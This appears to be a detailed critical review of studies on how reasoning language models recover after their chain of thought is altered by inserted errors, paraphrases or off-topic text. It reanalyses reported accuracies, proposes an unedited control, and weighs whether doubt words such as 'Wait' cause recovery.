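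Counting models supports the paper's claim better than averaging their scores does. At t = 0.1, seven of the nine models scored lower after a paraphrase than after an unrelated opening. The average for the unrelated opening is low mainly because it is a severe problem for EXAONE, whereas paraphrasing is a moderate problem for most models. Without EXAONE, the average rises to 90.9% for the unrelated opening and falls to 84.8% for the paraphrase (own calculation).

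The authors do mention that some interventions are particularly disruptive to some models, and name EXAONE after the unrelated opening and QwQ-32B after the Wikipedia text. These cases show how far a model can fall, in per cent:

| Model and intervention (maths) | t = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B, unrelated chain of thought | 48.7 | 59.8 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
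| QwQ-32B, Wikipedia text | 84.7 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 76.5 |
| QwQ-32B, unrelated chain of thought | 96.6 | 92.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Wikipedia text | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 83.1 |

EXAONE got 48.7% of its continuations right after a single off-topic sentence near the start, compared with 99.3% after a wrong step at the same point. A failure this large also limits the majority robustness score. A problem counts as majority robust only if at least five of its eight continuations are correct, so a model with 48.7% accuracy can be majority robust on at most 77.9% of the problems (own calculation).

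The inserted sentence resembles the way these models often begin a new chain of thought. EXAONE may treat the new topic as its actual task, especially when little of the original reasoning comes before it. That would explain why it recovers more often when the sentence is inserted later. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't break down the wrong answers by type. A breakdown would matter because a model that wrote an essay on coral bleaching would need a different remedy from one that returned to the problem but made an algebra mistake.

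Against the general trend, QwQ does worse when off-topic text comes later in its reasoning. After the Wikipedia text, its accuracy falls from 84.7% at t = 0.1 to 76.5% at t = 0.9, even though it has usually done most of the work on the problem by then. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be about 3.6 standard errors even if all eight continuations of each problem always succeeded or failed together (own calculation). Accuracy also falls after the unrelated opening, but hardly at all after random characters (98.5% to 97.8%). Both of the harmful changes replace the last step with readable text on another subject. The cause seems specific to QwQ, since on maths the other models generally did better when the off-topic text came later.

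### Whether larger models recover better

The paper concludes that larger models are generally more robust, and that the smallest model recovers worst in every case. The second claim is too strong, because the accuracy tables show the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, outscoring larger ones in some cases. At t = 0.1, it scored 82.5% on maths after the unrelated opening, while EXAONE, with 32 billion parameters, scored 48.7%. At t = 0.9, it scored 83.1% after the Wikipedia text, while QwQ scored 76.5%.

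The four R1-Distill-Qwen models allow a fairer comparison of sizes, because they come from the same developer and the same teacher. After a wrong step at t = 0.1 on maths, the 1.5B model scored 81.6%, the 7B model 96.8%, the 14B model 98.8% and the 32B model 97.5%. Most of the improvement comes between 1.5B and 7B. After a paraphrase, the 7B model scored highest of the four, at 86.3%, compared with 81.3% for the 14B model and 83.2% for the 32B model.

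So the evidence that larger models do better comes mostly from one very small model doing badly. Other tests, covered in a later section, cast further doubt on whether size generally helps.

### Results on science and logic

Scores were consistently lower on the science problems than on maths. Even after a correct step at t = 0.1, the nine models averaged 88.6%, compared with 96.0% on maths. The paraphrase lowered scores the most at that point. Compared with a correct step, it reduced R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 79.8% to 55.5% and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's from 90.9% to 70.1%. By t = 0.9, the averages for the paraphrase, the Wikipedia text and the unrelated opening were all close to 89%, compared with 91.0% for the correct step (own calculation).

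On the logic puzzles, the unrelated opening had the lowest average at every timestep. Four models scored below 65% after it at t = 0.1:

- EXAONE-Deep-32B, 41.0%
- R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 55.8%
- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, 57.9%
- R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 64.8%

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 89.5%, well above the 14B model from the same family. QwQ scored 98.7%, so its trouble with off-topic text on the maths problems does not carry over to these puzzles.

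Von Recum and colleagues write that in science and logic, neutral insertions (random characters and Wikipedia text) cause the largest drop and paraphrasing causes smaller ones. They base this on majority robustness, which can rank the interventions differently from accuracy. At t = 0.1, however, accuracy drops more after the paraphrase in science and after the unrelated opening in logic than after the neutral insertions.

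On the logic puzzles, the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, oddly did better after a paraphrase than after a correct step at all five timesteps, for example 72.8% against 64.6% at t = 0.1. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases, and it probably tidied up or even corrected some of the small model's reasoning while rewording it. If so, the paraphrases partly helped the small model, which is another reason to check what an intervention does to the content.

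### Several wrong steps in a row

A model that recovers from one wrong step might still fail after several. To test this, the group inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic puzzle traces, starting at t = 0.3, and let the model write one paragraph between insertions. The percentages are again calculated over single continuations, with 2,608 for each combination of model and number of steps.

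| Model | 1 wrong step | 2 wrong steps | 5 wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 98.1 | 94.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano (8B) | 96.8 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 90.5 | 84.9 |
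| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 52.0 | 45.6 |

QwQ and EXAONE hardly changed. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed on 5.8% of its continuations after one wrong step and on 15.1% after five. The 1.5B model lost 17.8 points in total, 11.4 of them with the second step.

For the strong models, the five-step test is better evidence of robustness than the single-step test, because it depends less on whether each "wrong" step was really wrong. If only half of the steps were wrong and the labelling mistakes are independent, about 97% of the five-step runs still contain at least one real error. If only a fifth were wrong, 67% do. In that case, even if QwQ succeeded in every run without a real error, it would need an accuracy of at least 98.7% in the remaining runs to reach 99.1% overall (own calculation). These shares may be too high, since the model that writes the steps may fail repeatedly on the same puzzles,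 and the labelling mistakes would then not be independent. But QwQ's score leaves little doubt that it can reject ordinary mistakes on puzzles of this difficulty.

This experiment happens to repeat one condition from the main experiment, a single wrong step at t = 0.3 in a logic puzzle, so it also shows how well the scores repeat. The 1.5B model scored 63.4% here and 58.9% in the main experiment, a gap of 4.5 points. If both runs had used the same altered prefixes, random sampling would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.7 points (own calculation). All nine models scored higher here, though the other eight did so by at most 0.7 points. Something besides sampling probably differed between the runs, such as the wrong steps themselves.

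*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, warns that when software picks tokens with some randomness, the same model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's apparent improvement from 95.9% to 98.3% when a second wrong step is added is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

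### Letting another model finish

In all the experiments so far, each model continued its own traces. The group also ran a side experiment in which one model wrote the trace up to t = 0.3 and another continued after the intervention. They used three models and reported majority robustness, in per cent:

| Model that finished the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
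|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Accuracy depended far more on which model finished the reasoning than on which model started it. When QwQ took over the 1.5B model's traces, it scored 97.1%, only 2.2 points below its score when working alone. When the 1.5B model took over QwQ's traces, it scored 67.1%, only 1.8 points above its usual score. The paper doesn't specify the problem set for this experiment, but the scores seem to match those on the logic puzzles, where the 1.5B model's accuracy at t = 0.3 averages 64.1% over the seven interventions (own calculation). On maths, its accuracy is well above 80%.

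They take this as evidence that overall capability is the main factor in robustness. However, the set-up favours that result. At t = 0.3 about 70% of the original trace is gone, so the second model does most of the reasoning. All the traces also originally led to correct answers, so QwQ took over reasoning that was probably sound apart from the intervention. The experiment doesn't show whether a strong model can correct a weak model's reasoning after it has gone wrong. Starting from failed traces would test that, and swapping at t = 0.9 would give the first model's reasoning more influence.

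The 1.5B model also fails on about a third of the puzzles no matter where the opening steps came from. This fits the earlier suspicion that it first solved many of them by luck. If so, the interventions have little effect on its scores.

### The missing control

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often a model answers correctly when nobody changes its reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues don't report this rate, and the single success they required of each model can't replace it.

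On the science problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 79.8% after a correct step at t = 0.1 and 75.5% after a wrong one. The wrong step may not have caused all of the failures that followed it, because the model might have failed some of these problems anyway. The published scores are consistent with the model normally solving either 80% or 95% of the problems on a second attempt. If it normally solves 80%, the wrong step lowered its score by about 4 points. If it normally solves 95%, the wrong step lowered its score by about 20 points, and even the correct step did serious harm.

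On maths at t = 0.1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 91.9% with a correct step inserted, 93.8% with a wrong one and 93.3% with an invented fact. There is no obvious reason a false statement would help, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The model probably fails on about 6% to 8% of these attempts whatever is inserted.

Until someone runs the control, the correct step is the best substitute because it is the mildest of the seven changes. Comparing the other changes with it weakens one of the paper's main findings, that early interventions do more harm. On maths, average accuracy rises between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 by 2.8 points after a wrong step and by 2.5 points after a correct one. Almost all of the apparent benefit of a late error may therefore come from the model having less of the problem left to solve. The rise is 7.3 points for the unrelated opening and 9.9 points for the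 paraphrase, so timing does seem to matter for those two changes (own calculation).

The substitute has its own faults. The added step can be wrong, it can contain the answer, and its different style might disrupt the model's reasoning. It also comes from a larger model than most of those tested, which could help the weaker ones.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the true baseline is below 100% and varies along the trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut unaltered traces partway through and had the model write the rest again. When the original answer was correct, the new continuation often, but not always, reached it again. When the original reasoning was flawed, the model typically continued along similar lines and stayed wrong.

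*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a more detailed measurement. The researchers took traces in which Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, had failed on problems from AIME 2026, an American maths competition. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point, without inserting any text. They also measured how often the model succeeded from the question alone. In the traces they show, the success rate was high at early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low, presumably because the model had by then committed to a mistake. The same method would also work on traces that ended in a correct answer, though the pattern should be different.

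Without a baseline of this kind, a study can report how often models succeed after an intervention, but not how much accuracy they lost. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), such studies usually rely on that loss to infer which of the corrupted steps matter.

### How to run the control

The tester cuts each trace at the same five points as before, leaves the text unchanged, and samples eight continuations with the same settings as in the altered runs. The settings matter because the group generated the original traces with each model's recommended settings but used common settings for the continuations, so a model's success on the original trace may not reflect how well it does under the common settings.

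Adding this control to the whole study would take 416,520 extra continuations, one for every seven that the group sampled (own calculation), because the same control works for all seven interventions.

The comparison should then go problem by problem. Let $d_i$ be the accuracy on problem $i$ without a change minus the accuracy with it. If a model gets 7 of 8 continuations right from the unedited prefix and 5 of 8 from the altered one, $d_i = 0.25$. Majority robustness would miss this loss completely, because both results count as a success. The average of $d_i$ over all $n$ problems is the effect of the intervention, and its standard error is

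$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

This is the formula for paired comparisons in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), applied here to two conditions instead of two models. It accounts for the eight continuations being related, because each problem contributes only one number. It is also usually more precise than comparing two separate averages, since a hard problem lowers both scores and the effect mostly cancels out in the difference.

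Random characters, Wikipedia text and the unrelated opening need a second control, because they also damage or replace the model's last step. Deleting that step and inserting nothing would show how much of the effect comes from the loss alone. If QwQ did just as badly on maths after a plain deletion at t = 0.9, the lost step would explain its poor results rather than the Wikipedia text.

The control could also replace the rule that every model must have solved a problem once. A tester could keep the problems that a model solves in, say, at least seven of eight unedited continuations. The tester should then measure the baseline on eight new continuations, because some problems would pass the first round by luck, and reusing those continuations would make the baseline look too high.

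## Whether expressions of doubt bring about recovery

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the models' robustness largely to doubt, which they call a central recovery mechanism. After an intervention, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no." before they returned to the problem. If doubt does cause recovery, developers could make models more robust by training them to doubt more. But a model might also write "Wait, no." because it has already found the mistake. In that case the words don't cause the recovery, and adding more of them would do little.

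### How the group measured doubt

The group used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to label whether each of the 20 sentences after an intervention indicated that the earlier reasoning contained errors or irrelevant information. The same model had written most of the interventions. The doubt rate is the share of sentences it labeled as indicating such problems.

The baseline doubt rate, measured over runs of 20 consecutive sentences from random positions in undisturbed traces, was 0.153, or about three sentences in 20. The rate rose after every intervention except the paraphrase. The rise was small after a correct step and large after the neutral and adversarial changes, and it ended within about five sentences.

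To see what the models were writing, the group took 100,000 of the flagged sentences and used software to group similar ones. Here are five of the ten largest groups:

| Sentences | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,105 | "Wait, no." | Rejects the last statement |
| 978 | "Let me switch gears and focus on that." | Returns to the problem |
| 517 | "Wait, actually, is that correct?" | Asks for a check |
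| 400 | "Wait, no, wait, that's a different topic." | Points out a digression |
| 297 | "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m." | States a mathematical fact |

The last group is ordinary maths about greatest common divisors, which the classifier probably flagged by mistake. Another of the ten largest groups also includes plain calculations.

### What the doubt rate measures

Only some of these sentences express doubt in the usual sense. "Is that correct?" does, but "that's a different topic" is a confident and accurate remark if the previous paragraph was about slavery and the problem is about a two-digit number. The classifier's prompt covers errors and irrelevant information, so a yes after an inserted error may mean that the model found the error. The doubt rate after such insertions would then partly reflect how often models detect the error, and a high rate is to be expected in models that recover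 openly.

The classifier also receives each sentence without the problem or the earlier reasoning, so it can't distinguish justified objections from mistaken ones. A model that wrongly rejects a correct step gets the same score as one that catches a real error.

To check the classifier, the group had four annotators label 400 sentences. The classifier agreed with their majority about as well as they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). It flagged 99.5% of the 200 sentences that expressed doubt, but these were probably easy to recognise because a GPT model had written them as variations on ten sentences from the data. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the 200 sentences that expressed no doubt.

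That 12% is uncomfortably close to the baseline of 15.3%. Let $d$ be the share of sentences that really express doubt. If the classifier made mistakes at the same rates in undisturbed traces, then

$$0.153 = 0.995\,d + 0.12\,(1 - d)$$

This gives $d \approx 0.04$. About three-quarters of the sentences that the classifier flagged in undisturbed traces would be false alarms (own calculation).

The classifier can't have flagged 12% of non-doubtful sentences in the paraphrased traces, because their doubt rate was only 0.068 before the cut and 0.076 after it. Sampling error in the validation set doesn't explain the gap, since 24 false alarms in 200 sentences are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 17% (own calculation). The classifier probably makes fewer false alarms on the formal prose of a paraphrase than on the models' usual style. Subtracting 12 points from the baseline would therefore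 be a mistake, and part of the drop in doubt under paraphrase may come from the classifier instead of the models.

The rises after the other interventions are safer. A constant rate of false alarms would make a rise look slightly smaller, not larger.

### The argument for doubt as a cause

The authors base their conclusion on three observations:

- The doubt rate rises after most interventions.
- It is slightly higher in traces that end in a correct answer.
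- It falls after a paraphrase, and so does accuracy.

The interventions very likely caused the rise in expressions of doubt, since the experimenters decided where to make them. But this doesn't show whether the doubt leads to recovery.

Doubt is only weakly correlated with recovery, and the paper states that doubt isn't sufficient for it. The paper also reports that larger models respond with doubt more consistently and that the smallest model has the most trouble recovering. If the comparison of successful and failed traces mixes strong and weak models, or easy and hard problems, doubt could be correlated with success without contributing to it. The researchers could avoid this by comparing the eight continuations of the same altered prefix, which share a model and a problem. They already have the data to do this.

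The paraphrasing results also show only a correlation between doubt and accuracy, because the paraphrase changed more than the expressions of doubt.

An expression of doubt could plausibly accompany recovery without causing it, or help cause it. The conflict between an inserted claim and the problem may already affect the model's internal activations, making both "Wait" and the correction more likely. Or the model may happen to produce "Wait" through random sampling, which then makes text that questions the last step more likely. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to change only the expression of doubt.

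### Adding "Wait" after the intervention

Von Recum's group ran a test of this kind on the logic puzzles. They appended "Wait" directly after each intervention, let the models continue, and calculated how much majority robustness changed. This took 91,280 continuations per model. The table shows the average gain over the nine models in percentage points. The second column gives the share of wrong answers in the main experiment, without the added "Wait" (own calculation).

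| Intervention | Wrong answers without "Wait", t = 0.1 (%) | Gain from "Wait", t = 0.1 | Gain from "Wait", t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chain of thought | 25.4 | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| Wikipedia text | 10.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrase | 11.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Invented fact | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong step | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct step | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

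After the unrelated opening, a single word seems to have prevented most of the failures at t = 0.1. This comparison is rough because the second column counts single continuations, while the gains count puzzles. EXAONE-Deep-32B benefited most, gaining an average of 10.9 points at t = 0.1 across all seven interventions. Its scores after the other six were already too high to rise much, so it must have gained at least about 48 points after the unrelated opening (own calculation). QwQ-32B, which rarely failed on these puzzles, gained 0.3 points on average.

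This result makes sense given how the models work. After a sentence such as "Okay, so I need to think about how quantum entanglement works", a model is likely to keep writing about quantum entanglement. Adding "Wait" makes it likely to leave that topic, and it can return to the original problem because the problem is still in the prompt. So the test is good evidence that a word of doubt can bring a model back from a digression.

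It is much weaker evidence that doubt repairs errors. After wrong steps and invented facts, the gain was about one point or less, hardly more than after a correct step. Gains this small might be noise, since the nine models' average accuracy differed by 0.8 points between the group's two runs with a wrong step at t = 0.3 (own calculation).

Doubt may still help models recover from errors, despite the small gains. The models may already write "Wait" after most errors they can fix, in which case adding the word would have little effect. There was also little room for improvement. Only 8.1% of answers were wrong after a wrong step, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced more than half of those wrong answers (own calculation).

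To test whether models need expressions of doubt to recover, an experimenter would have to suppress them, for example by setting the probability of "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words to zero while the model continues from the altered text. If this lowers accuracy more after a wrong step than after an unedited prefix, the expressions of doubt were helping the model recover. A second test would append a neutral word such as "So" instead of "Wait", to see whether any interruption is enough to end a digression. Von Recum and colleagues report neither test.

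### Recovery without a written correction

When Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes, some models usually recovered without correcting the error in their chain of thought. The researchers graded the conclusion of the chain of thought and the final answer separately. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was given an opening that stated 3 + 4 = 6. Its chain of thought carried the error through to a total of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

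The group tested three models distilled from R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On grade-school maths problems, the models reached the right answer after a wrong chain of thought in 55% to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected the inserted error in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, the right answer followed a wrong chain of thought in 41% to 59% of cases. Without an inserted error, this happened in less than 2% of cases.

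Qwen3-4B behaved more like the models in von Recum's examples. It openly recovered from the error in 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones. It reached the right answer despite a wrong chain of thought in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model has to express doubt to recover, but they aren't conclusive. The categories depend on whether the chain of thought ended in the right result, not on whether it contained words of doubt. A model that wrote "Wait, is that right?" and then kept the error would fall into the same category as one that kept the error without expressing doubt.

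Phan's group believes that the models silently detect and correct the error, which they call a hidden critique ability. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the final answer, and this time adds 3 and 4 correctly. To test this, the group hid the question so that the model had only the corrupted chain of thought. In another version, they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in both. However, a chain of thought usually repeats the numbers from the question, so the model could probably still redo the sum. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, since the pattern also persisted on newly made problems.

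The group's other evidence comes from the models' activations, the internal values that a model computes for each token. They averaged the activations over correct final answers that followed a corrupted chain of thought, did the same for correct answers that followed a sound one, and called the difference between the two averages the critique vector. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on the grade-school problems with errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

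The group also looked up which tokens the vector makes more likely. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" ranked first, and "however" and "but" were also in the top ten. For Qwen3-4B, the list included "wrongly" and "Nope". These results are consistent with the same internal state making both recovery and words of doubt more likely, in which case the model could recover whether or not it wrote those words.

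Phan's group also appended "Wait", but each time the model was about to end its chain of thought. Here the errors were real, and accuracy improved for all four models. The models distilled from R1 had rarely corrected these errors openly, so appending "Wait" could help them more than it could help the models in von Recum's test. It also made the models reason for longer, which may have helped as much as the expression of doubt.

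### What doubt does to correct reasoning

Doubt can also lead a model to abandon correct reasoning. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured both effects in four models without reasoning training. The models solved maths problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave percentages for their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. The models' average confidence at that step was still above 95%, so their stated confidence was almost no help in detecting the error.

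Theron cut the solutions right after the wrong step, changed both confidence figures to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own figures and added a sentence that began with "Wait" and identified the step as containing an error. Theron also tested the 95% and 10% figures on solutions that were correct up to the cut. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer, in per cent.

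| Model | Wrong step, 95% confidence | Wrong step, 10% confidence | Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | Correct so far, 95% confidence | Correct so far, 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Changing 95% to 10% gives the model no information about what went wrong, yet it raised the success rate in all four models. This is clearer evidence than von Recum's that an expression of doubt can lead a model to correct a real error. The "Wait" sentence worked better, but it also marked where the error was, which Tyen's group had already found to help. The figures for Phi-4 are less certain than the others because they come from 25 faulty solutions.

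The same low figure also made every model lose some solutions that had been correct so far. Whether it pays to add doubt therefore depends on how often the doubted step is really wrong. Let $\pi$ be that share, $\Delta_w$ the gain in accuracy after a wrong step, and $\Delta_c$ the loss after a correct one. Adding doubt raises accuracy overall if

$$\pi\,\Delta_w > (1 - \pi)\,\Delta_c, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \pi > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_w + \Delta_c}$$

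For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0 points, so more than 56% of the doubted steps would have to be wrong for the gain to outweigh the loss. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

In a second version of the experiment, Theron told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence was below 50%. When confidence was set to 10%, Llama followed the instruction, using words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of its continuations after a wrong step, but it reached the right answer in only 32.5%. It used such words almost as often (91.7%) after correct reasoning, so its doubt no longer depended on whether anything was wrong. Its accuracy after correct reasoning was 53.4%, compared with 76.2% when confidence was set to 95%.

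Unnecessary doubt may do less harm to reasoning models. In von Recum's test, adding "Wait" after a correct step had almost no effect on the average score at any timestep. But every model had already solved those puzzles once, so it could probably recover a correct step it discarded. Theron chose problems that each model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, where a lost step is harder to replace. The critique vector also harmed correct reasoning in a few cases. Adding it made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to report errors in solutions that had none.

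### Training models to recover

Von Recum and colleagues suggest training models to write "Wait" more readily after a disturbance. Developers could add examples of recovery to the training data or reward more varied styles of reasoning during reinforcement learning, though the group didn't try either.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, did train small models on examples of recovery, although their models take an explicit action to go back instead of writing "Wait". Their method, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions, broken into steps. The model then tries continuations from various points in a solution, and a program checks each step against the rules of the task. When an attempt fails, the program identifies the step at which the attempt left the right path and creates a training example that teaches the model to go back to that step and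 give a reason. The model trains on these examples along with successful ones, and the cycle repeats.

When the trained model later backtracks, software deletes the abandoned steps. The software can also leave a short note about what went wrong so that the model doesn't repeat it.

In the most direct test, the model has to find a path to a goal through a hidden network. It sees only the moves available from its current position, so a move can look fine but lead to a dead end several steps later. The group also used 4×4 Sudoku and Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with Pyligent and with training on correct solutions alone.

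| Task | Model | Correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 82 |
| Sudoku, expert | Qwen3-4B | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 50.4 |

(The gain on Blocksworld is 13 points in the paper's abstract but 21 in its results table.) The gains persisted when the Sudoku models also had to explain each move in words. Their scores rose from 31% to 58% on the mixed puzzles and from 20% to 34% on the expert ones.

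On the hidden network, the model trained only on correct solutions probably lacked the ability to go back. It went back about once in every two tasks, while the Pyligent model went back about twice per task and returned to exactly the right point nearly half the time.

In Blocksworld, going back explains much less of the gain. Before any training, Qwen3-4B went back an average of 114 times per task and solved none. The Pyligent model solved nearly 700 tasks that no other model solved, and going back helped with just over 11% of them. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the additional successful attempts in the training data.

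More training on failures wasn't always better. When the group tripled it, the Sudoku models got better at choosing where to return to, but the Pyligent versions usually solved fewer puzzles. Training a reasoning model to write "Wait" more often could have the same problem, since the model also has to learn when to stop and how to continue.

The method also relies on a program that can check every step exactly, and such checking is much harder when the reasoning is in loose prose. Beresnev's group let their models make their own mistakes and never altered the models' reasoning from outside, so it remains open whether this kind of training would help a model recover from an intervention.

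## Why paraphrased reasoning led to more errors

Von Recum and colleagues also use doubt to explain their paraphrasing result. They conclude that reasoning models are "not style-invariant", because rewording the reasoning so far makes them less accurate even when the content stays the same. This was true of six of their nine models, while the other three were hardly affected.

### Which models lost accuracy

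The table shows percentage accuracy at t = 0.1. The study has no unedited control, so the scores after a correct step serve as the comparison.

| Model | Maths, correct step | Maths, paraphrase | Science, correct step | Science, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 72.5 |
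| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 70.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano (8B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 89.2 | 75.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.1 | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The first six models lost between 6 and 19 points on maths and between 11 and 25 on science. The last three lost at most about a point. The split is less clear on the logic puzzles, where Phi lost 3.4 points and the 1.5B model gained 8.2.

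DeepSeek distilled five of the six affected models from R1, and the sixth is Nvidia's Nemotron. Size doesn't explain the split, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.6 points on maths while QwQ, with the same number of parameters, lost 0.3. The training method might explain it, because a distilled model learns by copying finished traces from one teacher and may have little practice at reasoning well in any other style. That would fit Li and Goyal's finding that distilled models inherit their teacher's weakness at recovering. But the three unaffected models come from three different companies and differ from the rest in many ways. DeepSeek-R1 itself was not tested, so these results can't show whether R1 has the same weakness or whether distillation created it.

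### The authors' explanation

The explanation in the paper has four steps:

1. The paraphrase removes hedges and self-corrections, which cuts the doubt rate to less than half its usual level.
2. The model continues in the same assured style, with a doubt rate almost as low.
3. With less doubt, the model checks less and stops sooner.
4. It therefore makes more mistakes that it doesn't catch.

The evidence for the second step is good. The rate in the continuation may be low only because the classifier makes fewer false alarms on formal prose, but that would still mean the model had started writing formal prose itself.

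The third and fourth steps are weaker. After a paraphrase, QwQ's traces were 44% shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. Nemotron's traces became more than three times as long, but its maths accuracy still fell by 19 points. Stopping early therefore can't explain Nemotron's errors, and it barely reduced QwQ's accuracy.

### Whether the paraphrases lost content

A simpler explanation, that the paraphrases left something out or got something wrong, could account for the average loss on logic but probably not for all of the loss on maths and science. If a model failed every time it continued from a paraphrase that GPT-5.1 had judged not equivalent to the original, and the other paraphrases did no harm, it would lose at most 7 points on maths, 2 on science and 8 on logic. The six affected models lost an average of 14.1 points on maths, 17.0 on science and 6.8 on logic (own calculation).

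Content missing from the paraphrases could explain the whole drop on logic, about half of it on maths, and very little of it on science, where the paraphrases were most faithful and the drop was largest. The judge read only 100 science traces, but even a true failure rate of 7%, about the highest this sample allows, would be far too low to explain the drop there. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B to lose 24.3 points on science this way, about 30% of its paraphrases would have to be bad enough to ruin every continuation (own calculation).

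The chain of thought also has little content to lose at t = 0.1. By then the model has often only restated the problem, which is still in the prompt, and chosen some notation.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view and classes paraphrasing as a way of corrupting the reasoning. The paper is mainly about differences between languages. It proposes that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which should happen more often in languages with little training text. The researchers tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. When they replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite, the probability of the original answer fell noticeably for 4% of the knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. The average fall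 did not grow in this way on maths and logic questions, which the model has to work out in any language.

In the paraphrase test, another model reworded the first three-quarters of the reasoning and the tested model wrote the rest. This changed the answer in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for the one-word mistake. Resck's group give two reasons for calling the paraphrase corruption. First, the paraphrases differed a lot from the original text, with a median similarity of 0.68 to 0.82 depending on the language, compared with at least 0.99 for the one-word mistakes. Second, on knowledge questions, both changes altered more answers in languages with less training text, as one would expect if both did the same kind of damage.

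The similarity score is poor evidence that the meaning changed. It depends on how many characters differ, so a perfect paraphrase in new words would also score low. The comparison between 16% and 8% is also not quite fair, because a one-word mistake leaves the rest of the reasoning in place, including any conclusion already reached, whereas after a paraphrase the model writes the last quarter again and can reach a different conclusion. Some answers may also have changed from wrong to right, since the models' accuracy was only 67% in English and 31% in Yoruba.

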